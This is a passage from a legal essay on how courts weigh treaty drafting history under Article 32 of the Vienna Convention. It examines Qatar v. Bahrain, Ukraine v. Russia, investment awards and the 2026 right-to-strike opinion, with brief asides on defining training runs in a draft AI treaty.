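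The timetable for the mediation supported the same conclusion. The Minutes provided for Saudi mediation until May 1991 and again while the case was before the court. If the parties had to negotiate a special agreement in between, the mediation might stop during those talks, and permanently if they failed. Bahrain argued that the opening words of its formula, "The Parties request", indicated that both states had to apply. The judges replied that the formula came from a special agreement that the parties had never concluded, and that in the Minutes it defined the dispute and let each state present its own claims.

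The court found that the text allowed Qatar to sue alone, so it did not need drafting history to determine the meaning. It still looked at the history for confirmation, but "with caution", because the record consisted of two drafts and some amendments, with no account of the discussions. The judges acknowledged that the Omani draft had expressly let one state sue alone and that the ministers had not kept that wording. But the final text did not require the two states to act together either, and the judges were "unable to see why" dropping the wording that suited Qatar should mean that Bahrain was right. They found the record too inconclusive to confirm their reading, but they kept to it. The permanent judges divided nine to four, and the two judges appointed by the parties for the case each voted for the side that had appointed him.

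The case went ahead, and Bahrain did reasonably well. In the International Court of Justice's 2001 judgment on the merits, Bahrain kept the Hawar Islands, while Qatar kept Zubarah and won the smaller island of Janan.

### What the deletion proved

The court's point about logic is correct, though limited. Negotiators who delete a permission have not necessarily agreed on a prohibition. They may have thought the words unnecessary, or they may have failed to agree and left the question open.

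Qatar gave an explanation of the first kind, saying the change made it clear that both states had the right to apply alone. Schwebel (1995), in his *Dissenting opinion*, wrote, "One has only to read this argument to reject it." The Omani wording already plainly gave each state that right, so two governments that wanted it would have left the sentence unchanged. Schwebel, then the court's vice-president, asked why Bahrain would have insisted on the change, if not to prevent either state from suing alone. The majority did not answer this question. They had argued that Bahrain's reading would leave the phrase "once that period has elapsed" without effect, and he replied that their own reading left the deletion without effect.

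Another dissenter, Shahabuddeen (1995), cited a close precedent in his *Dissenting opinion*, a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland. When the two governments negotiated a clause on going to court, Britain wanted the words "at the request of either party", to make clear that one state could apply alone. Iceland preferred "at the request of the several parties", but gave way. When Britain later sued alone, the court recounted this exchange in its 1973 judgment accepting the case. Shahabuddeen reasoned that if the inclusion of such words in a treaty matters, their removal during drafting must matter too. He also thought that the majority had made too much of the gaps in the Doha record, since almost any record could be fuller and this one showed who had presented the draft, who had changed it and in what order.

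The ministers may also have left the question open because they ran out of time. The court suggested that the Gulf crisis might explain why they had not agreed on a more explicit text. In that case, the outcome depends on which rule applies when the text doesn't settle the question. Schwebel thought the court has jurisdiction only if both states share an intention to give it. On that view, Bahrain had to prove only that the two states had never agreed that one could file alone, not that Qatar had agreed to joint filing. Qatar's fallback argument was that both states had already consented to the court's jurisdiction, and that either could then apply unless they had ruled this out. The majority did not consider this argument because they had found the right to sue in the text. If the words were neutral, the choice between Schwebel's position and Qatar's should have decided the case.

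A deletion proves much less if something else in the treaty explains it. In a 2021 case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether a convention's ban on discrimination by "national origin" covered current nationality. When the convention was being drafted, France and the United States proposed a sentence saying that it did not, then withdrew it. The judges drew no conclusion from the withdrawal, because another provision had dealt with the two governments' concern.

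There was no such explanation at Doha. Bahrain, which had long resisted letting Qatar sue on its own, asked for a change to the words now in dispute, and Qatar knew about the change and accepted it. The dissenters gave the more convincing account of what the deletion meant. They also had a good case that the text was already ambiguous. "May" fits joint filing as well as separate filing, and "once that period has elapsed" can simply mean that neither state may go to court during the mediation. Schwebel called *al-tarafan* "quintessentially unclear". If he was right, Article 32 allowed the judges to determine the meaning from the drafting history, and Bahrain did not need them to override the text.

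### Can a record that confirms also contradict?

In an essay published the following year, Schwebel addressed the harder case, in which interpretation under Article 31 gives a clear and reasonable meaning but the drafting history contradicts it. Article 32 lets an interpreter consult the history "in order to confirm" such a meaning. He argued that if the interpreter may cite the history only when it agrees with the text, this permission has almost no effect, because a clear meaning doesn't need confirmation. Interpreters try not to read any clause of a treaty as having no effect. He concluded that an interpreter who consults the history to confirm a reading may also use it to correct that reading.

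Schwebel found some support in the records of the Vienna conference, though surprisingly few delegates had discussed the point. The Portuguese delegate asked what would happen if someone looked for confirmation of an apparently clear text and found a different meaning. The delegate answered that good faith seemed to require taking that meaning into account. Schwebel knew of nothing in the records that contradicted this. He added that states and courts used drafting history so freely that a rule that it may only confirm a meaning could hardly be customary law. That mattered because Articles 31 and 32 bound Qatar and Bahrain only as customary law.

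The argument about empty clauses also works against him. If drafting history could correct any clear text it failed to confirm, Article 32's conditions for using that history to determine meaning would have no effect either.

A position in between probably fits both halves of the article best. When the record fails to confirm a reading, the interpreter goes back to Article 31 and asks whether the text was as clear as it seemed. Schwebel quotes a similar remark from 1964 by Mustafa Yasseen, a member of the International Law Commission, that one sometimes had to look at the preparatory work to find out whether a text's clarity was deceptive. On this view, confirmation is a real check, but a text that is still clear on a second reading keeps its meaning.

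### What the drafters of Article 32 expected

Many commentators disagree with Schwebel. Mark Villiger, who wrote a commentary on the Vienna Convention, holds that a result reached under Article 31 "will always prevail" over one that the supplementary means suggest. Mortenson (2013), in *The Travaux of Travaux*, quotes that sentence as typical of the prevailing view, but he thinks that view gets the history wrong. He read the minutes, drafts and internal papers of the bodies that prepared the Convention, some of them unpublished, and concluded that its drafters expected interpreters to consult drafting history in any seriously contested case.

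The disagreement is older than the Convention. In the early 1950s the Institut de Droit International, a learned society, debated rules on treaty interpretation. Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the International Court, wanted interpreters to look for the parties' intention and to use drafting history whenever a treaty's meaning was disputed, even if the text seemed clear. Gerald Fitzmaurice wanted them to start from the text, and the rules the institute finally adopted were closer to his view.

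Humphrey Waldock, who drafted the rules for the International Law Commission, also started from the text. In 1964 he proposed letting interpreters use outside evidence of intention to confirm a term's ordinary meaning, to determine the meaning when the ordinary one was ambiguous or absurd, or to show that the parties had used the term in a special sense. Article 32 keeps the first two uses. Article 31(4) now covers special meanings but does not mention drafting history.

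At the Vienna conference the American delegation, which included the Yale law professor Myres McDougal, proposed merging the two articles into one unranked list of factors that included drafting history. In April 1968 delegates rejected this by 66 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions. Commentators often treat the vote as a decision to keep drafting history subordinate. According to Mortenson, the delegates were voting against McDougal's theory of interpretation, in which an interpreter would reconstruct a treaty from scratch to suit good public policy, and they objected to his using the records for that purpose. Mortenson also found that a few delegates tried to restrict drafting history to texts that were ambiguous or absurd, and lost every time. The delegates themselves relied heavily on drafting history when they argued about existing treaties.

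The defeat of the American proposal shows that most states would not put negotiating records on the same level as the text. But the restrictive proposals also failed, which is good evidence that most states did not want to exclude the records whenever the text was clear. Neither set of votes settles the Portuguese delegate's question, because a government could vote to let judges check a clear reading against the record without wanting the record to override that reading.

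Mortenson's method is also somewhat circular, because he uses the drafting history of Article 32 to show how much drafting history should count. He replies that Schwebel and others have shown that the article is at least ambiguous, so even a strict interpreter may look at its history. He does not claim a complete legal argument, and he accepts that consistent later practice might have displaced what the drafters understood in 1969.

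That practice is mixed. In 1950 the International Court of Justice said it was "not permissible" to consult drafting history when the words had a natural meaning, but in recent judgments it has tended to call doing so unnecessary. Mortenson lists Qatar v. Bahrain among the decisions in which judges may have played down evidence of intention in favour of a strained reading of the text. He also quotes the legal scholar Jan Klabbers, who could not think of a serious lawyer who would not look at some of the preparatory work, if only to reconsider a conclusion.

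### Predictability, fidelity and states that joined later

The practical case for letting a clear text prevail is that everyone can find it. Negotiating records may be long, incomplete or hard to obtain, and a delegate can insert a self-serving statement to use in a later dispute. Under this rule, negotiators also know to put the conditions they want in the text. If Bahrain wanted to exclude separate applications, it could have asked for the words "the two parties acting together".

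In Qatar v. Bahrain, though, putting the text first did not make the law very predictable. Fifteen judges disagreed about whether one sentence was clear, so neither government's lawyers could have predicted the result with much confidence.

The case for drafting history is that states make concessions to have words removed as well as added. If interpreters ignore a deletion, the state that asked for it does not get what it bargained for. Its negotiators will probably insist on an express prohibition next time, which could prevent agreement at a summit with many states. Both sides can therefore claim to be helping negotiators. For a small treaty whose parties all took part in the negotiations, honoring the bargain seems more important.

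The case for using drafting history is weaker when a state joined later, because that state accepted a text and was not party to any bargain behind it. The Permanent Court's 1929 ruling on the river Oder protected such states by excluding the drafting record altogether. Mbengue (2016), in *Rules of Interpretation*, reports the main objection to that approach, that interpreters would have to read one treaty by two methods, depending on whether the state had taken part in the talks. He concludes that the other parties may cite drafting history against a state that joined later only if the record was published or otherwise available when it joined, and not if anything prevented that state from consulting it.

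This condition is sensible, but it does not remove all the unfairness. A small foreign ministry may have access to thousands of pages of minutes but no staff to read them. It is fairer to hold that ministry to a record that supports one of two plausible readings than to one that reverses the only reading the text suggests. An interpreter can allow for this by giving the record less weight in the second case.

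### Three lawful routes around an apparent meaning

Even commentators who side with Villiger accept that drafting history can sometimes defeat the reading that first comes to mind.

The easiest way to bring in drafting history is to show that the text remains ambiguous after a full reading under Article 31, though lawyers have never settled how much doubt this takes. Lauterpacht thought any disagreement was enough, while Mortenson notes that a few others seemed ready to deny that real ambiguity would ever arise. In practice, a party relying on the history should first show that the words give its reading some support. The dissenters in Qatar v. Bahrain were strongest on this point.

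Drafting history may displace the text altogether only when applying the text as it stands would produce a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result, an exception Waldock wanted "strictly limited". A conflict between the text and the drafting history is not enough. Schwebel stretched the rule when he suggested that the majority's treatment of the preparatory work was itself manifestly unreasonable, since Article 32 applies that test only to the interpretation of the treaty.

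A party that claims a special meaning does not have to show that the text is ambiguous or absurd, and Waldock's 1964 proposal suggests that drafting history is a proper way to prove the claim. But the parties must have shared the intention, so Bahrain would have needed evidence that Qatar also understood *al-tarafan* to mean "both together". Qatar accepted the amendment without objection, but that is only weak evidence of a shared understanding.

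The same arguments would arise over the four post-training runs that each stay under the draft agreement's limit but together exceed it. Suppose an earlier draft had set a "cumulative" limit and the negotiators deleted that word. The developer's government would argue, as Bahrain did, that they had decided to count each run separately. Its opponent would reply, like the majority in 1995, that the final text does not require separate counting. Since "training run" can plausibly mean one run or a planned series, the text is probably ambiguous enough for Article 32 to allow the drafting history to be used to determine its meaning, but the deletion alone might not settle much. The negotiators could have removed "cumulative" to protect a company that continues training someone else's published model, without meaning to let one developer divide its own planned training into four runs.

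## The terrorist financing convention: drafting history that narrows a broad definition

In a 2024 case between Ukraine and Russia, the International Court of Justice decided that the drafting history confirmed its reading of the treaty, whereas in Qatar v. Bahrain it had kept its reading despite finding that the history did not confirm it. This time the treaty defined the disputed word, and the definition looked much broader than the meaning the judges adopted.

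The International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism (1999) defines "funds" broadly. Article 1 covers "assets of every kind", whether tangible or intangible, movable or immovable, and however acquired. The definition also includes legal documents that show title to such assets, and it lists examples such as bank credits, travellers cheques, shares and bonds. Under Article 2, a person commits an offence by providing or collecting funds intending them to be used for terrorist acts, or knowing that they will be. States that join must investigate suspects, freeze funds and help with one another's inquiries.

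Ukraine sued Russia in January 2017, accusing it of failing to stop people, including Russian officials, from supplying money, weapons and training to armed groups in eastern Ukraine. One of these was the group Ukraine blamed for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. Mälksoo (2024) explains in *Application of the International Convention* that the court has no general jurisdiction over wars, so Ukraine had to base its case on conventions that gave the court jurisdiction. If "funds" did not include weapons, most of Ukraine's complaints about the east would fall outside the case.

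### Two readings of "assets of every kind"

Ukraine argued that states define a word in a treaty when they want it to have a special meaning. It said that the convention's drafters had done so, and that a weapon is plainly a tangible, movable asset. The French and Spanish texts supported Ukraine, since *biens* and *bienes* can mean property in general. Ukraine also argued that the drafting history showed that the negotiators meant to cover contributions in kind, even heavy weaponry.

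Russia relied on the list of examples. Every item on it is a form of payment or has a monetary value of its own, and people can legally buy and sell it. Russia's lawyers said that the words for "assets" in the Arabic and Russian texts have a financial meaning, and that the Arms Trade Treaty and several Security Council resolutions treat financing separately from the supply of weapons. They also cited the drafting history, claiming that the negotiators had discussed only financial resources.

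### How the court reached the narrow reading

In its judgment of 31 January 2024, the International Court of Justice (2024) followed the steps of treaty interpretation in the order set out in the Vienna Convention, which binds both states.

The judges began with the text and accepted that "assets of every kind" is broad, but they observed that the listed documents ordinarily prove title only to certain assets, such as currency, bank accounts, shares or bonds. They inferred from the words "but not limited to" that funds go beyond traditional financial assets. Gold, diamonds, artwork, oil and cryptocurrency could all qualify, and so could land, because the definition mentions immovable assets. But the judges held that such assets count only when someone provides them for their monetary value "and not as a means of committing acts of terrorism", a condition that Article 1 does not contain.

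For context, the judges turned to four other articles. Article 8 covers freezing and seizing funds. Article 12 forbids states to refuse legal assistance by citing bank secrecy, and Article 13 prevents them from treating the offence as a fiscal one when another state requests extradition or legal assistance. Article 18 covers financial transactions and the movement of cash across borders. The judges concluded from these provisions that funds must have a financial or monetary character.

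They found the convention's object and purpose in its title and preamble, which both refer to the financing of terrorism. In their view, the states had set out to suppress only one form of support for terrorism.

The judges considered the drafting history last. France had proposed the original text, and the judges thought the record showed concern that international law had no means of tracing and punishing people who gave money to terrorist organisations. They said the delegations' proposals for Article 1 also focused on financial support. An article on the treaty's origins, *Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (2000), fits this account. Before the French initiative, the UN General Assembly had asked states to consider measures against suspicious movements of funds and mentioned organisations that claimed charitable, social or cultural goals.

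The court therefore held that "funds" means resources provided or collected for their monetary and financial value, which excludes weapons and training camps. It found by thirteen votes to two that Russia had failed to investigate some of the alleged financiers, and rejected Ukraine's other claims under this convention by ten votes to five.

### The judges who disagreed

The vote was ten to five, but according to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 January 2024* (2024), only three of the five judges in the minority, Bhandari, Charlesworth and Pocar, rejected the majority's definition of "funds". The other two, Donoghue and Sebutinde, differed from the majority over Russia's duties to assist Ukraine and, in Sebutinde's case, to prevent financing. Tomka and Tuzmukhamedov wrote in support of the definition. Tomka added that the court should have settled the point in 2019, before the two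 governments produced a mass of evidence about weapons.

*Separate opinion of Judge Bhandari* makes the fullest argument from the text. After quoting the definition, Bhandari wrote, "One could stop here." He considered the definition to be the special meaning that Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to apply. He thought the majority should have asked what "assets" means instead of repeatedly returning to the everyday financial sense of "funds". He also thought the majority had mistaken the definition's list of example documents for a list of assets. Weapons have a market price, and he found it arbitrary that transferring oil could be terrorist financing but transferring ammunition could not. He argued that goods can have both monetary value and a practical use, since a group could sell a delivery of gasoline or burn it in the vehicles it uses for an attack.

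Pocar (2024), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Pocar*, objected mainly to the consequences of the majority's test. Under it, giving weapons to a terrorist group is an offence if the giver knows the group will sell them, but not if the giver knows the group will fire them. Similarly, a house counts as "funds" if the group trades it for weapons, but not if the group holds hostages in it. Pocar thought this gave supporters of terrorism an absurd incentive to send weapons rather than money. He also called the argument from the treaty's purpose circular, because to finance something is to provide funds for it, and the treaty defines funds as assets of every kind. By his count, the court dismissed nine of Ukraine's twelve relevant requests for legal assistance because they concerned weapons, ammunition or military equipment.

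Charlesworth accepted that the convention focuses on financial assets but thought it also covered other assets. She expected the majority's distinction to confuse governments about when they have to act.

The dissenters have the stronger argument on the text, because its wording is surprisingly broad if states wanted only a financial rule. The majority's case is stronger on context, since rules about bank secrecy and fiscal offences would be an odd way to regulate arms shipments, and a treaty that covered every useful object would come close to a general ban on material support.

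### What the record said about "property"

Pocar called the majority's survey of the drafting history "selective" and quoted passages it had not discussed. An early draft defined funds as "cash, assets or any other property, tangible or intangible, however acquired". In the working group, some delegates wanted to delete "or other property" as superfluous, others wanted to delete "assets", and others wanted to keep both. Some preferred to read "property" as covering only "arms, explosives and similar goods". The drafters later removed the word "property" because, according to the working group's report, the definition of funds already included it.

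This is better evidence than the Doha record, which contained a deletion but no explanation. If the delegates dropped "property" because "funds" already covered it, the deletion cannot show that they meant to leave weapons out. It doesn't quite prove that they meant to include weapons either, because only some delegates linked property with arms, and the passages Pocar quotes don't show that the rest agreed.

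Bhandari found other proposals that covered more than money. Switzerland had suggested "funds, assets or other property", and Britain "cash or any other property". He concluded that the drafting history could at best "point either way".

### Did the history only confirm the reading?

In the judgment, the judges state their conclusion about weapons when they discuss context, two paragraphs before they mention the negotiations. Their arguments from context and purpose would support the same result without the drafting history.

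The drafting history seems, however, to have done more than confirm the judges' reading. Immediately after saying that it confirmed that reading, they wrote that a "good-faith interpretation" had to take account of the drafting states' concerns. They said those states were concerned with how terrorists acquired money, not the weapons they might buy with it. As evidence, they cited the negotiators' worry about real and sham charities that collected money for terrorist groups. But good faith is part of Article 31, the general rule, so the judges let the negotiations help determine the meaning without meeting the conditions of Article 32.

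To meet those conditions, the majority would have had to say openly that "assets of every kind" was unclear or led to an absurd result. That would have been awkward, because the phrase's breadth does not make it ambiguous. The majority avoided the argument by describing the drafting history as confirmation of its reading.

The majority's silence about "property" supports the same conclusion. An interpreter who was really testing a reading against the record would have to explain the passages that seem to contradict it. The majority may have had a good explanation, but they did not publish one. The court found the record inconclusive in 1995, when it mostly weighed against the court's reading, and found that a mixed record confirmed its reading in 2024. Neither record changed the result, and it is hard to see what kind of record would have. This is the main problem with confirmation as courts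 practise it. *The Interpretative Practice of the ICJ*, a study of the court's case law, gives a more generous description, arguing that the judges have been flexible about both their approach and their materials.

Mälksoo's explanation has little to do with the treaty's text or drafting history. He suggests that the majority treated Russia gently, possibly to avoid estranging it further from international courts, and that they may have feared the court would lose prestige if Russia ignored a harsher judgment. Nobody outside the court can test this, but judges' published reasons are not necessarily the ones that persuaded them.

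The drafting history probably helped produce the narrow reading, though context and purpose seem to have mattered more. The judgment alone cannot show how much the history mattered, because both governments had argued about the negotiations in their pleadings, so the judges knew each side's view of the record before they decided what the text meant.

### An experiment with students and experts

In *Does Exposure to Preparatory Work Affect Treaty Interpretation?*, Shereshevsky and Noah (2017) compared readers who had seen a treaty's drafting history with readers who had not. The participants were students in international law courses and experts in the field. Earlier research had shown that exposure to inadmissible evidence affects decisions in civil and criminal cases. Shereshevsky and Noah wanted to know whether people who interpret treaties also have difficulty disregarding drafting history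 when they are supposed to.

Students who had seen the drafting history interpreted the treaties differently from students who had not. Shereshevsky and Noah found no such effect among the experts and concluded that experts might be better at discounting irrelevant information.

This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants Article 32 to work as written, since the judges of the International Court are experts. But failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one, especially in a group that is hard to recruit in large numbers. The experts were also doing an exercise, whereas the judges in Ukraine v. Russia had a case before them for seven years, and skilled lawyers on both sides were trying to make the record persuasive. And the experiment tested whether people can ignore drafting history, while Article 32 allows judges to read it and cite it as confirmation, so even judges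 who could ignore it if the rules excluded it may still give it too much weight.

Dunoff and Pollack (2017), who wrote a reply to the study, described it as one of the first experimental studies in the *European Journal of International Law*. The result for students may matter in practice because many of the officials and company lawyers who apply a treaty from day to day are not specialists in international law.

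### How investment tribunals use drafting history

*A Sliding Scale Approach to Travaux in Treaty Interpretation* (Shirlow and Waibel, 2021) reviews how tribunals have used drafting history when deciding foreign investors' claims against governments. The dominant approach is to respect the Vienna Convention's distinction between confirming a meaning and determining one, but some tribunals have been what Shirlow and Waibel call "cavalier" about it. Tribunals also disagree about why they should consult drafting history, when they may do so, and which documents it includes.

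Their main example is a 2014 decision in Churchill Mining's claim against Indonesia. The investment treaty between Britain and Indonesia provided that the host state "shall assent" to arbitration. The tribunal had to decide whether those words gave consent in advance or only promised it for later. Both sides said they had looked for the negotiating record without success. During its deliberations, the tribunal learned of an unpublished award in another case where Indonesia had filed the record. The company then found the documents, and both sides commented on them.

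One of Indonesia's three drafts offered unconditional advance consent, but the final text did not. The tribunal reasoned that Indonesia had at least been comfortable with the idea, and that neither side's negotiators seemed to care about the change in wording. It held that "shall assent" was equivalent to "hereby assents" and that it could hear the claim. Bahrain would have drawn the opposite inference from the same sequence of drafts. Shirlow and Waibel object that if both delegations were indifferent, the tribunal had no basis for resolving the doubt in the investor's favour.

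A month later Indonesia announced that it would terminate all 67 of its bilateral investment treaties, and by February 2020 at least 30 terminations had taken effect. Commentators have suggested a link to the Churchill decision, though the timing is the main evidence.

Shirlow and Waibel propose that interpreters weigh each document by how much it reveals about the parties' joint intention, instead of asking whether it counts as drafting history. On that scale, a working group's stated reason for dropping "property" would count for more than one delegation's proposal. The method would make selective quotation easier to spot, because judges would have to explain the weight they gave each document, but they could still give the most weight to the documents that suit them.

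### "Any computational process"

In the draft agreement to halt superintelligence, a training run is "any computational process" that optimizes an AI's parameters, which is about as broad as "assets of every kind". A government that wanted to leave generated text out of the count could argue as Russia did. It would cite minutes showing that the negotiators were worried about changes to a model's parameters and discussed little else, as confirmation that only the updating steps count. The draft's list of examples would help it less than the convention's list helped Russia, since reinforcement learning and self-play both normally involve generating output, whereas travellers cheques have nothing to do with weapons. Still, a government that wanted generated text to count should not rely on "any" alone, because "every" was not enough for Ukraine. Negotiators who want it to count should name it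 in the definition and refuse to delete it later if a colleague calls it redundant.

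## The right to strike: when the text is silent and a treaty body fills the gap

Ukraine and Russia disagreed about a word that their treaty defined. A longer dispute at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, was about strikes, which the ILO's Convention No. 87 of 1948 does not mention. The convention protects the freedom of workers and employers to form organisations. A committee of experts gradually read a right to strike into it, and employers objected that the drafters had never meant to include one. On 21 May the International Court of Justice held by ten votes to four, in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), that the convention protects the right.

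At the ILO, employer and worker delegates negotiate and vote on treaties alongside governments, but only states can ratify them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026), 158 countries have ratified Convention No. 87, and the United States has not. Because employers and unions cannot join the convention, their later objections and endorsements are not the practice of the convention's parties.

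### The words in the convention

Article 3 gives workers' and employers' organisations the right to draw up their rules, elect their representatives, "organise their administration and activities" and formulate their programmes. Article 10 defines an organisation as one that exists to further and defend the interests of workers or employers. The unions combine the two articles to argue that a strike is one of a union's activities, because a union organises it to defend its members' interests.

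The employers' first argument was that the text never mentions a right to strike. According to Equal Times, a news site that takes the unions' side, they argue that the accepted rules of interpretation therefore require reading the text as containing no such right.

Neither argument settles the matter. "Activities" is broad enough to include strikes, but the other items in Article 3 are mostly internal matters such as rules, elections and administration, so the phrase could mean only that a government may not run a union's affairs. Article 3 also gives employers' organisations the same rights as unions, so if organising activities includes stopping work, it might also include lockouts, which the Court's opinion does not mention. On the other side, the convention's express limits do not mention strikes. They require organisations to respect the law of the land and let each state decide how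 far the guarantees apply to its armed forces and police.

### What the drafters wrote in 1947 and 1948

The passage in the drafting history that best supports the unions comes from the start of the negotiations. In 1947 the American Federation of Labor proposed that the ILO study how far states recognised and protected the right to strike. The International Labour Office, the ILO's secretariat, said this question related "directly to the problem of freedom of association". But when the UN's Economic and Social Council formally sent the subject of trade union rights to the ILO, its resolution did not mention strikes.

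The Office then sent governments a questionnaire whose only question about strikes concerned public officials. Some countries excluded civil servants from the right of association, and the Office believed their legislatures' real aim was to prevent strikes. It therefore asked whether the convention should say that recognising officials' right of association "should in no way prejudge" their right to strike. Most governments that replied said yes.

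The Office left the provision out anyway, and its explanation is the passage that best supports the employers' case. It wrote in its report for the 1948 conference that several governments seemed right to stress that the text "relates only to the freedom of association and not to the right to strike". The conference would consider strikes under a separate agenda item on conciliation and arbitration.

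This is better evidence than the bare sequence of drafts in Qatar v. Bahrain, because the Office gave a reason in a report prepared for the conference that adopted the convention. That reason was not limited to public officials. This evidence is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the delegates knew they were creating a right to strike.

The drafting history is weaker evidence that governments agreed to exclude a right to strike. The Office was a secretariat, and its summary went further than most of the replies. By the Court's count, very few governments said anything about strikes in general. The Netherlands wanted the convention to leave the subject alone, and Norway wanted to keep it strictly separate from freedom of association. The provision that the Office dropped was a disclaimer about officials, so removing it did not take away a right granted in an earlier draft. The separate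 item never produced a rule on strikes. The ILO's 1951 recommendation on voluntary conciliation and arbitration provides only that nothing in it limits the right to strike.

### How the committee's reading grew

The ILO's Governing Body appoints the 20 members of the Committee of Experts as individuals, and they examine governments' reports on applying the conventions. In 1959 the Committee saw a "possibility" that a ban on strikes would conflict with Convention No. 87. By 1973 it considered a general ban a considerable restriction on the rights in Articles 3 and 10, and in 1983 it called such a ban incompatible with the principles of freedom of association. In 1992, 44 years after the conference adopted the convention, the Committee stated that the right to organise activities "includes recourse to strikes".

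It also worked out when governments may restrict that right. The ILO's *Introductory Note* (2023), which accompanied the documents it sent to the Court, lists three exceptions, none of which is in the convention: public servants who exercise state authority; services whose interruption would endanger life, personal safety or health; and, for a limited time, acute crises.

Other ILO bodies took a similar view. In 1952 the Committee on Freedom of Association, which hears complaints and has government, employer and worker members, called the right to strike an essential part of union rights, but it did not link the right specifically to Convention No. 87 until 1977. Since 1971, five commissions of inquiry have also found that the convention protects the right to strike.

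Employers' representatives began to challenge the reading in 1989. In 2012 they refused to discuss any case involving strikes in the conference committee that reviews states' compliance, and the committee examined no cases that year. It has avoided the subject in its conclusions on Convention No. 87 ever since. Bellace (2014) argued in *The ILO and the right to strike* that the 2012 challenge went against a view that people at the ILO had generally accepted, and that governments, employers and workers there had consistently recognised a right to strike. "Generally accepted" slightly overstates the agreement, since employers had been objecting for 23 years, although they only began long after 1959.

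The employers also disputed the Committee of Experts' authority, arguing that the ILO's constitution leaves interpretation to the International Court of Justice. In 2013 they asked the Committee to print a caveat in its reports. The next year the Committee gave something to both sides, writing that it must determine the "legal scope, content and meaning" of the conventions but that its opinions are "non-binding".

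### The referral and the hearings

In July 2023 the workers' group asked the Governing Body to put two questions to the Court: whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike, and whether the Committee of Experts had the competence to say so and to specify the right's limits. The second question was dropped from the resolution before the vote. On 10 November the Governing Body referred the first question to the Court by 33 votes to 21, with 2 abstentions.

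The employers had wanted a negotiation instead. The International Organisation of Employers' *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* acknowledged a right to strike but argued that the ILO's annual conference should settle its scope in a new convention, protocol or recommendation. The day after the referral, the Governing Body declined to put this on the conference's 2024 agenda. One clear advantage of the employers' proposal was that the conference could have written detailed rules, which a court was unlikely to supply.

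Eighteen states and five organisations spoke at the hearings on 6 to 8 October 2025. Harold Koh, for the International Trade Union Confederation, warned that if the Court found no right to strike in the convention, employers would contest the right "country by country", starting where courts were compliant. Roberto Suárez Santos, for the employers, replied that the convention "neither explicitly nor implicitly covers the right to strike", according to The Standard's *Top UN court to rule on right to strike*. Suárez Santos added that national strike rules vary too much for an abstract right to resolve the differences.

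A more technical argument, based on Article 5 of the Vienna Convention, could have changed the result. Article 5 preserves an international organisation's own rules for treaties adopted within it. Some participants said that the ILO had a practice of giving drafting history particular importance, because that history records what employers and workers agreed along with governments. The Ghana News Agency's *TUC Ghana commends International Court of Justice for historic public hearings* (2025) reported that the ILO's legal adviser, Tomi Kohiyama, also told the judges that the organisation's three-part structure reinforces the importance of preparatory work. This makes some sense, since employers and workers cannot ratify a convention but have a formal say in its meaning through the negotiations. The Court was not persuaded that the practice amounted to a rule of the organisation, and gave the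 drafting history only the role it has under Article 32.

### How the Court weighed the evidence

All fourteen judges agreed that the Court should answer the question. Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud voted against the answer. The majority took the evidence in this order:

| Evidence | Vienna Convention | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The convention's words, context and purpose | Article 31(1) | The convention protects the right |
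| States' practice as proof of agreement | Article 31(3)(b) | No agreement, because some states objected |
| Two UN human rights covenants of 1966 | Article 31(3)(c) | Support the right |
| Drafting history | Article 32 | Inconclusive |
| Practice of a "significant majority" of states | Article 32 | Confirms the right |
| Statements of the ILO's supervisory bodies | Article 32 | Confirm the right |
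| Regional treaties and court decisions | Article 32 | Confirm the right |

The judges applied a rule from their earlier cases that a treaty's silence on a subject excludes it only if the text, context, and object and purpose point to exclusion. They found that a strike is "capable of falling within" the ordinary meaning of "activities", that nothing in the convention excludes it, and that striking is one of the main ways workers pursue the improvements the convention was meant to bring about. Judge Cleveland also made this argument from purpose in a separate declaration.

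The rule is sound, since no treaty can list everything it covers, but it establishes only that silence does not exclude a right. To show that states accepted one, the majority relied on a broad word and the convention's purpose. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, accepts the outcome because the treaty's central aim would be illusory without strikes, but argues that the Court needed stronger reasoning that respected state consent.

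The judges' use of the two covenants is their most doubtful step. One covenant expressly protects the right to strike, and the committee that monitors the other has long read the right into that covenant's guarantee of free association. Only four parties to Convention No. 87 belong to neither covenant. For the Comoros, Cuba and Kiribati, the judges cited dealings with ILO bodies that suggested acceptance, and for Saint Lucia they cited the lack of any sign that it had objected. From this they inferred a "common understanding" that Convention No. 87 protects strikes.

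Yet a few paragraphs earlier the judges had held that there could be no agreement to that effect because several states openly opposed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland had opposed the reading in the proceedings. The majority noted that Costa Rica and Switzerland had made no reservation to the covenant's article on strikes, but a state can accept a right in one treaty without believing that an older treaty already contained it. The covenant may even help the employers a little, because its drafters named strikes when they wanted to protect them.

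The majority said that the drafting discussions had focused on public officials and left the general question open. Tomka replied that strikes had come up only briefly and that the negotiators had treated them as tangential, which "leaves little doubt" that they never intended to include the right. According to UN News' *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026), Xue thought the Court should have concentrated on the text and drafting history, and called the opinion "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". Vice-President Sebutinde, who voted with the majority, found the text so clear that she saw no need to look at the history.

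The drafting history does not show that states agreed to exclude strikes from the convention permanently, so "inconclusive" is fair on that question. But it does suggest fairly strongly that they did not think they were including strikes, and the majority quoted the Office's explanation without answering it on that point. In *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the law professor Julia Emtseva credits the judges with examining the employers' best evidence openly, but wonders whether the Court has licensed itself to find drafting history inconclusive whenever the text already supports the result it wants. The worry is reasonable, because the Court did much the same in Qatar v. Bahrain.

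### When a treaty body's reading binds

The International Law Commission set out the rules on later agreements and practice in thirteen conclusions, which it adopted in 2018. They are not a treaty, but the Court cited them in the strike opinion and its reasoning follows them closely.

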